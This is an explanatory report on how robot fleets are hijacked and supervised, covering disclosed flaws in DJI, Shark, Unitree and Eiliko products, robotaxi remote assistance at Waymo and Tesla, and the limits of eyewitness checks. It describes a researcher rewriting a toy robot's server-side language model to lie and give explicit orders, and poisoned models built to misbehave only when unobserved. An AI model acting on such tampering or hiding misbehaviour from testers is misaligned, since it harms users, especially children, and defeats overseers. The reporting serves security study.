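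DJI comes closest to claiming that it noticed such a problem itself. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that DJI said it was already working on a fix before the flaw became public. But The Verge had contacted DJI before publishing, so the statement doesn't show that DJI's own monitoring found the flaw, much less that DJI caught Azdoufal using it.

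Shark's vacuums had a similar weakness. A researcher who goes by tokay0 found that he could use a digital certificate from one vacuum to command others in the same cloud region, and he confirmed this on two vacuums he had bought. Over 24 hours, he saw the kind of reply linked to the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers. That suggests how many vacuums might have been vulnerable, but nobody hacked that many. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that SharkNinja fixed the flaw on its servers in July 2026.

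The server may also run the learned model that chooses a robot's movements. OECD's *Critical Vulnerability in Hugging Face LeRobot AI Platform Enables Remote Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw in LeRobot, software from the AI company Hugging Face that includes such a server. An outsider could have run programs on the server without logging in, and no fix was available in April 2026. Anyone who controls the server could alter the movements it sends to every robot that depends on it.

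At a remote operations centre, the number of robots that one stolen login can control depends on how the operator divides up the work. If each desk can command only 20 of 10,000 robots, a captor gets just those 20. Letting any desk take over any robot makes it easier to cover for sick staff, but it also lets a captor take all 10,000. Shrestha and colleagues recount that in 2011 a computer virus got into the systems for American Predator and Reaper drones at Creech Air Force Base and recorded pilots' keystrokes during missions. Press reports at the time credited military security software with detecting it, but the virus kept returning after staff removed it. Nobody has shown that it gave anyone control of a drone.

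INCIBE warned in *CVE-2026-1442* (February 2026) that an outsider could alter the update files of Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids and robot dogs, and that the company's robots might then accept them as genuine. The weakness appeared to affect all the products Unitree was then selling. INCIBE added that nobody had publicly documented a way to insert an altered file into the update process, the one step missing from a working attack.

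Tampering with training data may leave the least evidence of all. Someone who adds misleading examples to the data could make the finished model misbehave in circumstances they choose. Those circumstances may never arise while anyone is watching, so the operator could test the model, approve it and install it on every robot. The software measurements would then match, because each robot runs exactly what the operator approved. In 2026, VicOne included poisoned models in a robot-hacking contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference. The contest took place in a simulator and isn't evidence that anyone has poisoned the models in a working fleet.

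### Valid signatures on hostile commands

When someone captures a robot through a legitimate channel, the commands or updates they send carry valid signatures. The operator's own system signs commands from a captor sitting at a staff member's desk, and the maker's real key signs a hostile update sent by the maker. The robot is working as designed when it accepts these commands and updates.

Checking signatures catches only captors who cannot sign commands properly. To catch the others, the overseer has to compare the commands with information from outside the command channel. For example, the overseer would have reason to question a properly signed instruction for a robot to wait outside a house for an hour on a day when nobody there had ordered anything, or a login from an employee who was on holiday.

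Misuse is even harder to detect, because the person using the login is authorized to use it. The evidence lies in the purpose of the command, which the robot's software usually cannot record.

### The Unitree G1

Outsiders have examined the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in detail at least twice. Piacente writes in *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* that laboratories and some police departments use it.

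*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) found that a G1 robot sent a status report to outside servers every 300 seconds without notifying its operator. Each report was about 4.5 kilobytes and covered the battery, the robot's orientation, the torque and temperature of every joint, and the state of its software. At that rate a robot would send around 1.3 megabytes a day. The researchers recorded the traffic for ten minutes, long enough for two or three reports.

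The paper calls the G1 a covert surveillance node, which goes further than its evidence. The researchers saw channels inside the robot that carried sound, video and lidar data, but they acknowledge they couldn't confirm that any of it left the robot. They also report that the robot sent about one megabit per second to the main server. If sustained, that rate was thousands of times what the status reports needed. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so an owner would have good reason to ask what else the robot was sending.

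Sending status data to a maker isn't capture, because the data doesn't let the maker command the robot. But *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that the G1's update service also receives commands, so someone who controlled the servers might be able to give orders as well as collect data. The researchers also found the same secret keys in every robot they considered, so anyone who extracted them from one G1 would have them for the rest. A flaw in the Bluetooth setup could let an intruder take control from nearby, and IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reported that the takeover could spread from one robot to another.

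The researchers then ran an AI security agent on the G1. The agent mapped the robot's connections and prepared an attack on Unitree's cloud service, which the researchers didn't carry out. The servers refused the agent's anonymous login attempts, but the researchers report that its probing set off no defences. They recommend such agents as a defence, and Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops this one, so he may have a commercial interest in the results. The researchers also rate the G1's security as the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot. Their comparison table lists the G1 as having no hard-coded secrets, which is difficult to reconcile with the shared keys.

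Unitree replied at first and then stopped answering the researchers, according to Piacente. It issued a public statement in late September 2025.

Unitree responded faster in 2026 than it had the year before. Olivier Laflamme, an independent researcher, spent about three months working on the G1, according to *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026). On 27 August 2026, he published two serious flaws in its EDU version. One of his attacks, launched from within Bluetooth range and without pairing, gave him control of the computer that runs the robot's motors, cameras and speakers. *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (Хакер, 2026) reports that he reproduced the flaws on four robots. He also showed that a captured G1 could attack another one, though he tested this on only two robots in the same room.

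Part of the problem was that Unitree's cloud service didn't check whether a robot belonged to the account making a request about it. Unitree corrected that in July, before Laflamme published. It also paid him a reward, which Fakti.bg puts at $5,000 and Modern Robotics & A.I. at $6,700. When the flaws became public, The Hacker News couldn't verify which software version fixed them (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026). Laflamme later pointed to a version released on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, but he hadn't tested it, so an owner who installed it would be relying on Unitree's claim.

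CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) reports that the Bluetooth flaw is not on the official list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. This is mildly reassuring, but a flaw is listed only after somebody notices an attack, and the owner of a G1 may have no way to notice one.

### Energize Lab's 68,000 robots

In October 2026 The Verge published an investigation of Eiliko, a small companion robot from the Chinese company Energize Lab. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that Azdoufal, who had earlier found the DJI flaw, could reach data from what appeared to be all 68,000 active robots, including 13 million conversations and more than 31,000 profiles of children. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* puts the number of conversations lower,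 at about 8.3 million.

A reporter bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes. Within minutes, Azdoufal had the full transcript. Azdoufal then remotely changed the robot's memory and instructions. It called the reporter Martha and insisted the Earth was flat, and in a later test it gave sexually explicit orders. Some safeguards still worked, and the robot warned against getting into a stranger's car.

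Azdoufal did take over the reporter's robot, with the reporter's knowledge. He claims that an attacker could do the same to all 68,000 at once, though he rightly didn't test this on other people's robots. The claim is plausible because Eiliko sends speech to servers in Beijing, where a language model composes the reply. "The brain isn't in the robot," he told Cybernews. Since he made his changes on the servers, the software on the toy presumably stayed the same, and an overseer who measured it would have found nothing wrong. Azdoufal believes that owners would have seen no sign of the change either.

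Eiliko is too small to do much physical damage itself, but a child may carry out an order that the robot couldn't. An overseer who watched only the robot's movements would therefore miss the main danger.

Origo's *13 millió beszélgetéshez férhettek hozzá* (2026) reports that The Verge's reporter tried for more than a month to get a proper answer from Energize Lab. The company later admitted the main flaws and apologised. It closed outside access, disabled the interface that allowed remote changes and suspended the robot's long-term memory, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *Tehlikeli oyuncak! Dünyada tepki topladı, Türkiye'de satışta*. None of these reports mentions any company monitoring that detected Azdoufal's activity as it happened.

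### A database of weaknesses

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group with links to DEF CON, launched a public database of weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the database's first results, which cover data up to 16 November. Attackers could use 897 of the 1,134 assessed weaknesses (79.1%) over a network or from nearby, and only eight required touching the hardware.

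The 79.1% figure is less informative about robots than it looks, because only 255 of the 1,134 records are specific to robots. Attackers could exploit 167 of those 255 (65.5%) over a network without logging in or needing a user to act. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software, though some of the others may have undocumented fixes. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but it stresses that this is its own analysis and not a count of attacks.

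These percentages are also shares of recorded weaknesses rather than robots. A single record may cover a laboratory machine with a few dozen owners or every vacuum a company has sold. Researchers tend to examine robots they can afford and connections they can test from a desk, which would raise the share of network weaknesses. VicOne helped to build the database, and the Robotic Hacking Village, the community's event, describes its organisers as the researchers behind VicOne's robot laboratory. The company benefits if robot makers worry about security, though that doesn't make the count wrong.

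The general finding dates back to at least 2017, when researchers at the security company IOActive found nearly 50 vulnerabilities in over a dozen robots, according to IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026).

### Demonstrations and real intrusions

Laflamme, tokay0 and Azdoufal reported the flaws they found, directly or through journalists. Their work shows that the robots they tested could be captured, but not that criminals had captured any. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports no public evidence that criminals used the Shark flaw. VicOne's tally of more than 20 public cases in 18 months combines incidents with vulnerability disclosures, so it isn't a count of attacks.

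Azdoufal found evidence that hackers had already broken into a server that Energize Lab shared with two Pakistani organisations. Cybernews doesn't report that the hackers changed any robot's behaviour, so this is a confirmed sign of intrusion and at most a possible capture.

In May 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities and shouted racist abuse through the speakers, which is how the owners found out. Ecovacs blamed passwords that customers had reused from other websites, which would have made the intruders' logins look valid.

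## Human supervision in real time

The owners of the hijacked Ecovacs vacuums discovered the problem because they were at home and heard the shouting. A robotaxi company has no staff in the car, so it has people watch screens in an operations centre. What they can prevent depends on their assigned job and on what the company's software lets them do.

### What a remote supervisor may do

A person is in the loop if the robot needs their approval before it acts, and on the loop if the robot acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. A missile launcher that fires only when an officer agrees has a human in the loop, and one that fires at anything incoming unless the officer cancels has a human on the loop. If the officer falls asleep, the first launcher does not fire, but the second still does.

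In remote assistance, a person advises a robot that keeps control of its own motion, whereas in teleoperation a distant person steers and brakes it. A remote assistant can tell a car that the left lane is open, for example, but can't steer it around a child.

California's 2026 rules require remote drivers to hold a dedicated permit, while remote assistants need only a valid driver's licence, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The original proposal would have required a permit for both.

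In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Six replied that their staff never drive the vehicles, and Tesla replied that its staff can, but only slowly. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, ruled out remote driving most firmly. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) states that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate its trucks from a distance. The delays in the table come from the seven companies' letters, which Markey's office published together, and from follow-up answers in the office's report on the investigation, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

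| Company | Strongest remote power it describes | One-way delay it disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Direct control at up to 10 mph | None |
| Waymo | Prompting a stopped car forward at 2 mph, never used outside training | Median of 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| Motional | Approving or suggesting a path, or directing the car to stop | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back |
| May Mobility | Approving or suggesting a manoeuvre | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
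| Zoox | Suggesting a path | 333 ms at worst |
| Nuro | Limited, structured advice | 200 ms |
| Aurora | Information and advice | None |

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help the vehicles. Markey's report argues that the public can't judge how autonomous the cars are without that number. Waymo objects that a raw count would mislead, because its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. The objection is fair, but Waymo could meet it by publishing a count of only the requests for which a car stopped and waited.

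Live supervisors in any role are useful only if they notice that something is wrong, understand it, have time to respond, have the means to act, and don't have too many other robots to attend to at once. If a supervisor met each of these conditions 95% of the time, and the failures were independent, all five would hold only 77% of the time. In a real emergency, several conditions are likely to fail together.

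### Noticing

Waymo's remote agents don't watch its cars continuously. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that they answer specific requests from a car's software. An exchange typically lasts seconds, and the agent then waits in a pool for a request from any other car. Tesla's staff also answer queued requests and can't connect to a car at will. Zoox says its staff monitor the fleet but get involved in a car's decisions only when the car requests help.

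When human agents supervise a car by answering its requests for help, the car's software has to detect the problems. This works when the software can tell that it is uncertain, for example at an unusual road closure, but it sends no request when it is wrong with high confidence. The arrangement is also poor protection against capture, since whoever has taken over a car has no reason to let it call for help. An agent might never see a captured car that drove smoothly and obeyed the traffic lights.

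The alternative is to have people watch all the time, which they do badly. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the people who supervise automated plants and aircraft. Vigilance studies had found that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge also pointed out that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. An operator who seldom has to step in gets out of practice, but is still expected to take over when something unusual happens.

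Motional's letter contains limited evidence of the same pattern. In 2022 about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and that share has since fallen to about 6%. The cars now get round most of those obstacles unaided, so the requests that still reach staff are much more varied.

Human supervision can fail even when the supervisor is well placed to intervene. In the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, the operator sat in the driver's seat with a steering wheel and brake pedal, had only one car to supervise, and faced no radio delay. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that she had been looking at her phone on and off throughout the trip. She looked back at the road about one second before the impact, more than four seconds after the software had detected the pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had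 time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The NTSB also criticised Uber, which had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Uber had recordings that could have shown its operators neglecting the road, but rarely reviewed them.

The robotaxi companies have acted on some of this. May Mobility gives its staff a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked and keeps their phones out of reach. Tesla uses software to monitor staff for signs of inattention. Waymo lets tired agents log out at any time and passes their work to someone else. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, some of them at night, with breaks and a fatigue programme. These measures are sensible, but the 12-hour shifts are hard to reconcile with the research Bainbridge described. None of the seven letters includes an error rate for the company's remote staff, so outsiders can't tell how well the measures work.

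### Understanding: the Austin school bus

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody inside approached a school bus that had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended while it picked up children. The car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

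The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published this account in March. In his report, Markey asks whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither seems likely to explain the mistake. His complaint about licences concerns Waymo's agents in the Philippines, about half of the total, and this agent was in Michigan. A typical delay of 150 milliseconds would hardly matter because the bus was standing still. The agent may have had a poor view or misread the question. Waymo measures its agents on handling time as well as correctness, which could encourage haste, although nothing published so far connects that to this mistake.

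All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, because the onboard software keeps final authority. Waymo gave the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. The company also wrote that it checks this behaviour in every software release. The reasoning is sound for collisions, because the car can use its live sensors to compare a suggested path with what is in the way.

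In Austin, however, the agent supplied a fact that the software had asked for rather than suggesting a path, presumably because the software couldn't settle the question reliably alone. A car can veto advice only when its own evidence is better than the agent's, and it tends to send questions on which its evidence is weak. The veto therefore offers the least protection where the car depends most on the agent. The car stopped, sent a question, and drove on after the reply, so the agent was effectively in the loop for that decision, although Waymo calls such answers advice.

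Markey's report says that the incident "casts doubt" on the companies' assurance, and it does cast some, because a Waymo car acted on a wrong answer about a traffic law. The software might still have braked if a child had stepped out, so the incident doesn't show that the car would have hit one. But the law makes drivers wait because a child can step out too late for anyone to brake.

The remote agent was also supposed to be a second safeguard against a known software problem. Waymo had recalled over 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they might pass stopped school buses, and it reported finishing the updates by mid-November. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix had failed, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents came after the update. A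 human check adds less protection if the scenes that confuse the software also confuse the person watching through the vehicle's cameras.

### Time

Waymo's median one-way message delay is 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 milliseconds from its centres abroad. A picture has to reach the agent and a reply has to come back, so the round trip takes about 300 or 500 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 4.2 or 6.9 metres in that time.

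Then the agent has to look at the scene, decide and enter an answer. Waymo puts the average total time at "a matter of seconds". If the total is five seconds, a car that kept moving at about 50 km/h would travel 69 metres before the advice arrived.

Waymo's remote agents advise the cars but don't drive them, so the extra 100 milliseconds each way on the link to the Philippines matters much less than the seconds an agent spends thinking. Markey's report emphasizes the slower link and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, which would be a strong objection if the agents drove the cars. The report is more persuasive in noting that no federal standard limits the delay, and each company has in effect chosen its own limit.

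In practice, remote assistants deal with collisions after they happen. In January 2026 a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reports that a remote agent called 911 after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. A car at 17 mph covers about 38 metres in five seconds, so no agent answering questions from Michigan could have prevented the impact. Waymo acknowledges this and leaves all emergency braking to the car.

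### The means to act

Tesla gives its remote staff more power than any of the other six companies does. They can nudge a car forwards or backwards, reboot its systems, change its destination and, as a last resort, drive it. They can start driving only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and its software grants them access, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. At that speed a car travels 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay, compared with 4.2 metres at 50 km/h, so the limit makes the delay much easier to manage. Tesla didn't disclose its actual delay.

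These limits suit the job Tesla describes, moving a stuck car without waiting for someone to drive out to it. They also mean that staff can't use direct control to stop a car that is already driving unsafely at 40 mph. An overseer who hears that Tesla's staff "can take over" might easily assume they could stop such a car.

Aurora argues that giving its staff no remote control protects its trucks from intruders. Interiano writes that neither Aurora's team nor outsiders can remotely control a truck on the road. An intruder who used a stolen login at Aurora's operations centre would find no steering controls, but attackers could still try other routes, such as a hostile software update. A company that withholds controls from intruders in this way also withholds them from its own staff, who may one day need to stop a truck that no longer responds to advice.

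Remote supervisors also can't intervene if the link fails, so the companies design their vehicles to reach a safe state by themselves, usually by pulling over. This is reasonable for one car on a quiet road, but it works less well when hundreds of cars do it at once in the same part of a city.

### Seventy agents and 3,000 cars

In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per agent. This ratio is only a rough guide to workload, because some of the cars are always charging or parked and some of the agents specialise in collisions and emergencies. Agents also have no fixed set of cars to watch, so their workload depends more on the number of requests than on the number of cars.

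Waymo doesn't publish how long an agent takes to handle a request. If each request takes 30 seconds, one agent could handle 120 an hour, and 70 agents could handle 8,400. Spread over 3,000 cars, that is 2.8 requests per car per hour.

If each car sends one request an hour at an unrelated moment, about 25 requests arrive in any half minute. That number will vary a little by chance, but it will practically never reach 70, so a car will almost always find a free agent. On an ordinary day, 43 cars per agent is a workable ratio.

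If every car sends four requests an hour, agents receive 12,000 requests an hour and clear 8,400, so the backlog grows by 3,600 an hour. After one hour, a car sending a new request waits about 26 minutes for an answer. Cars that are stuck waiting may send fewer new requests, which would slow the growth of the backlog.

The calculation depends on whether the requests share a cause. Seventy agents can handle thousands of unrelated problems spread over a day, but not a single problem that affects hundreds of cars at once.

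### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, and the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* claims that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, though, a car asked a remote agent for confirmation and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

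Waymo (2026) later gave the California Public Utilities Commission a timeline. Some traffic signals failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose far above normal, agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the commission's definition, the car couldn't proceed without outside help. Not all of these stops were at dark traffic lights, and Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to come and move it.

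One simultaneous request from each of the 829 cars would have been enough to create a queue. If 70 agents had spent 30 seconds on each request, they would have needed about six minutes to answer them all, and only 280 cars would have had an answer within two minutes. In reality, the cars weren't all in the area together, but each could meet another dark signal a few streets later, and the agents also had to help the rest of the fleet.

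The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, gives a harsher account. It reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. It also describes "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but this appears to be the number of stops, not cars. Its figure of 63 manual retrievals agrees with Waymo's percentages.

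In January a Waymo representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). That was true if the city's count of three is complete, but a small count is a poor measure of harm, since one of the three instances involved the ambulance.

Accounts differ on how much lost connections contributed. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the 5G network failed, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) also describes failed mobile networks. Waymo told the commission about a surge in requests and didn't mention lost connections, though both may have happened. The cause matters for prevention because extra agents would shorten a queue but wouldn't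 help a car that can't reach them.

City officials had trouble reaching Waymo too. One response took almost an hour, and CBS News reports that officials finally got through after the mayor called personally. Waymo apologised. The surge had slowed its emergency hotline as well as its answers to the cars, so people on the street who could see the problem couldn't report it to those able to fix it.

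Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's San Francisco outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He is mostly right, though the software was designed to make cars wait for confirmation. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). As a safeguard, Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are and takes robotaxis out of service if the load gets too high, according to its letter to Markey. Waymo took nearly an hour after the surge began to take its cars out of service.

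Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests and make more decisions without a person. This should prevent a repeat of the same jam. Waymo has therefore addressed its shortage of supervisors partly by reducing supervision, which may well be safe given how many dark signals the cars crossed successfully.

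California has also responded with a law, signed in September 2026, that will require companies to notify local governments during systemwide failures and to provide "local incident technicians" on site, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). It takes effect in July 2028.

At the city's hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote staff to cars or to say when it would have more capacity for emergencies. It had already published both numbers needed for a rough estimate of the ratio. Outsiders still don't know how many agents are qualified to answer a given kind of request, how many cars are on the road at the time, or how long each answer takes.

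Claims Journal carried reports in October 2026 that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000 vehicles. Keeping the ratio at 43 cars per agent would require about 467 agents on duty at once. Waymo expects to need fewer because its cars send fewer requests per mile as the software improves. But the average number of requests didn't cause the trouble in San Francisco, and a lower average won't by itself prevent hundreds of cars from sending the same question in the same hour.

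## What a witness can and cannot establish

A bystander at a junction can describe what a Waymo car did there, and people who distrust Waymo may prefer that description to the company's own. The bystander has no way to advise the car, though, whereas a Waymo agent can tell a waiting car that the junction is clear.

A witness watches a robot, in person or by live feed, and gives an account to people who weren't watching, as proof of what happened. Supervisors also watch, but they have the power to intervene, which a witness doesn't need.

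Witnessing requires no special chip, and a jury can understand it. Written out in full, the argument for relying on it has five premises.

1. The witness sees the events that matter.
2. The robot's visible conduct reveals who or what is controlling it.
3. What the witness sees is typical of what nobody sees.
4. The witness is honest, and free to look and to report.
5. The report arrives in time for someone to act on it.

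If all five hold, and witnesses report that a fleet's robots behave properly, an overseer can conclude that the fleet is behaving properly under its rightful operator.

A report of misconduct needs much less support, because one genuine sighting shows that it happens. On 23 September 2026 NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supported the allegation with three links to video footage. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that the agency opened a review 16 days later to decide whether to grant the petition, which concerns an estimated 1,000 cars. Three clips can't establish how often the cars speed, and may not establish that the automated driving system was on. But they got the regulator to look at a problem for which its record lists no manufacturer reports.

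### Events out of sight

A pedestrian can see a delivery robot run over somebody's foot, but not a stranger logging in to the operator's server. Azdoufal altered the reporter's Eiliko toy through the maker's servers, so a witness in the room would have had nothing to report until it started talking about the flat Earth.

Watching every delivery would also take too many people. If each delivery takes half an hour, the imaginary fleet's 200,000 daily deliveries add up to 100,000 hours, which would occupy 12,500 people on eight-hour shifts. That is more people than the firm has robots (10,000), so any affordable scheme has to rely on watching a sample.

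### Who or what is in control

In October 2024 Tesla invited investors, analysts and fans to a film studio in Burbank, California, where its Optimus humanoids poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors. *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) reported that employees elsewhere oversaw many of these interactions, although the robots walked under the control of their own software. Elon Musk didn't mention the employees' role in his webcast remarks. Gene Munster, a technology investor who attended, said he had been "fooled".

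The robots' behavior gave some clues. Electrek (2024) noticed that one robot, chatting about the San Francisco Bay Area, asked whether a guest lived in "Santa Clarita", which is in Southern California, when it evidently meant Santa Clara. The same robot heard an unusual pronunciation of "Los Gatos" and replied with the common one. Electrek took the mix-up for a human error, but a language model can also confuse two similar names. Better evidence came from people who knew how the robots were controlled. A robot bartender told a guest that a human was assisting it, and an engineer told the technology commentator Robert Scoble that the robots used AI to walk but otherwise had remote human help. Tesla later confirmed the assistance, according to Notebookcheck's *Tesla confirms Optimus bots at Robotaxi event were human-assisted* (2024).

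Guests at the Tesla party who couldn't tell whether an employee or a program was controlling a robot would have had no better chance of recognizing an intruder at the controls. An employee steering a Tesla robot at a Tesla party isn't capturing it, and Tesla may not have planned to mislead anyone. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose report the Los Angeles Times carried, that Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks before the party, too late to get the software ready.

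Viewers of a video can establish even less. In October 2025 Musk said that Optimus's movements in a martial-arts clip were "AI, not tele-operated" (Fortune, 2025). He may well have been right, but nobody could confirm it by watching the clip.

Bystanders can also be wrong about who is controlling a vehicle when a person is plainly visible in it. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes crash reports, previously kept partly confidential by Tesla, which suggest that remote operators were driving during at least two robotaxi crashes in Austin. Both times, a safety monitor was sitting behind the wheel. In the July 2025 crash, the remote operator sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. An honest and attentive passer-by would probably have blamed the person in the driver's seat, or perhaps the software, a mistake that the company's own report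 corrected.

Most remote help leaves no visible sign, so even a passenger who took a hundred rides couldn't work out how often it happens. The companies refuse to publish the number, which Tesla told Senator Markey is a trade secret. Missy Cummings suspects a different motive. She told Wired, as Futurism recounts, that the figures would reveal "how not-capable these systems really are".

### Opening up the robot

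When the Chinese carmaker XPeng unveiled its humanoid IRON in Guangzhou in November 2025, the robot walked so smoothly that many people online insisted it was a woman in a suit. The next morning the chief executive, He Xiaopeng, released a video of the robot's inner workings. That evening the company switched IRON on in front of an audience and cut open the covering of one leg to show the machinery, according to City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot*. The robot then walked off the stage, according to newmobility.news' *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage* (2025).

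Cutting the leg open was a good test because it exposed something hard to imitate with a costume. Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike* reports that some sceptics then switched to claiming that the suit contained a person with a prosthetic leg. That is far-fetched, but one mechanical leg doesn't strictly rule it out, whereas opening the chest would have.

Even fully dismantling IRON would have answered only the audience's question, by showing that nobody was inside it. Somebody could still have been steering it from another room, as Tesla's employees had done with its robots in Burbank.

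### The cars behind the robotaxis

On 22 January 2026 Musk announced that Tesla had started robotaxi rides in Austin "with no safety monitor in the car". Tesla's official account went further and called the rides "full unsupervised". Hurd (2026), in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’*, reported that a rider's video showed other cars following the robotaxi, and concluded that the safety monitors had moved into those cars.

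The passengers were right that nobody was in the driver's seat, but they needed a wider view to learn that the ride might still have human backup. SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised* observed that even a 14-minute film of a whole journey couldn't verify that the car was unsupervised. The film also couldn't establish whether the people behind the robotaxi had a way to stop it or were only recording it.

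Six days later, Musk partly clarified this by telling investors that "as of maybe yesterday or so" the cars no longer had a chase car, which implies that they had one before (transcript published with MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report*, 2026). He added that Tesla was being very cautious because it wanted no injuries. Following a new robotaxi is a sensible precaution, but calling the rides unsupervised was a problem.

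A witness who sees no car following a robotaxi today can confirm that this precaution has ended, but the car's absence is no evidence of whether someone is watching through the robotaxi's cameras.

### Three hundred clean deliveries

A witness who sees a few robots behave well can only assume that the others behave the same way. That would have been a poor assumption about Tesla's robotaxi fleet in Austin in January 2026. *Tesla Robotaxi Rides Without Safety Monitors Begin in Austin* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that, according to Tesla's head of AI, only "a few" of the cars were running without monitors. A ride in a car with a monitor was therefore weak evidence about the cars without one, and vice versa.

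Choosing the sample at random solves this problem, but a random sample can still be too small. Suppose that each delivery fails with probability p, independently of all the others. The chance that n deliveries in a row succeed is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, statisticians commonly look for the p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

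(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n independent trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the method. If the true rate were 3/n or higher, n trials without a failure would occur at most about one time in twenty.

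For 300 watched deliveries, 3/n is 1%. The imaginary firm makes 200,000 deliveries a day, so a witness who saw 300 flawless ones could not rule out 2,000 bad ones every day. To lower that limit to 20 a day, which is how many deliveries a single captured robot makes, the witness would have to see 30,000 flawless deliveries.

The trials also have to be independent. If the witness spent the day with 15 robots and watched each one make all 20 of its deliveries, the total would still be 300 deliveries. But capture affects a whole robot at a time, so these count as only 15 trials for capture. The exact formula then gives a limit of 18%, or 1,800 captured robots.

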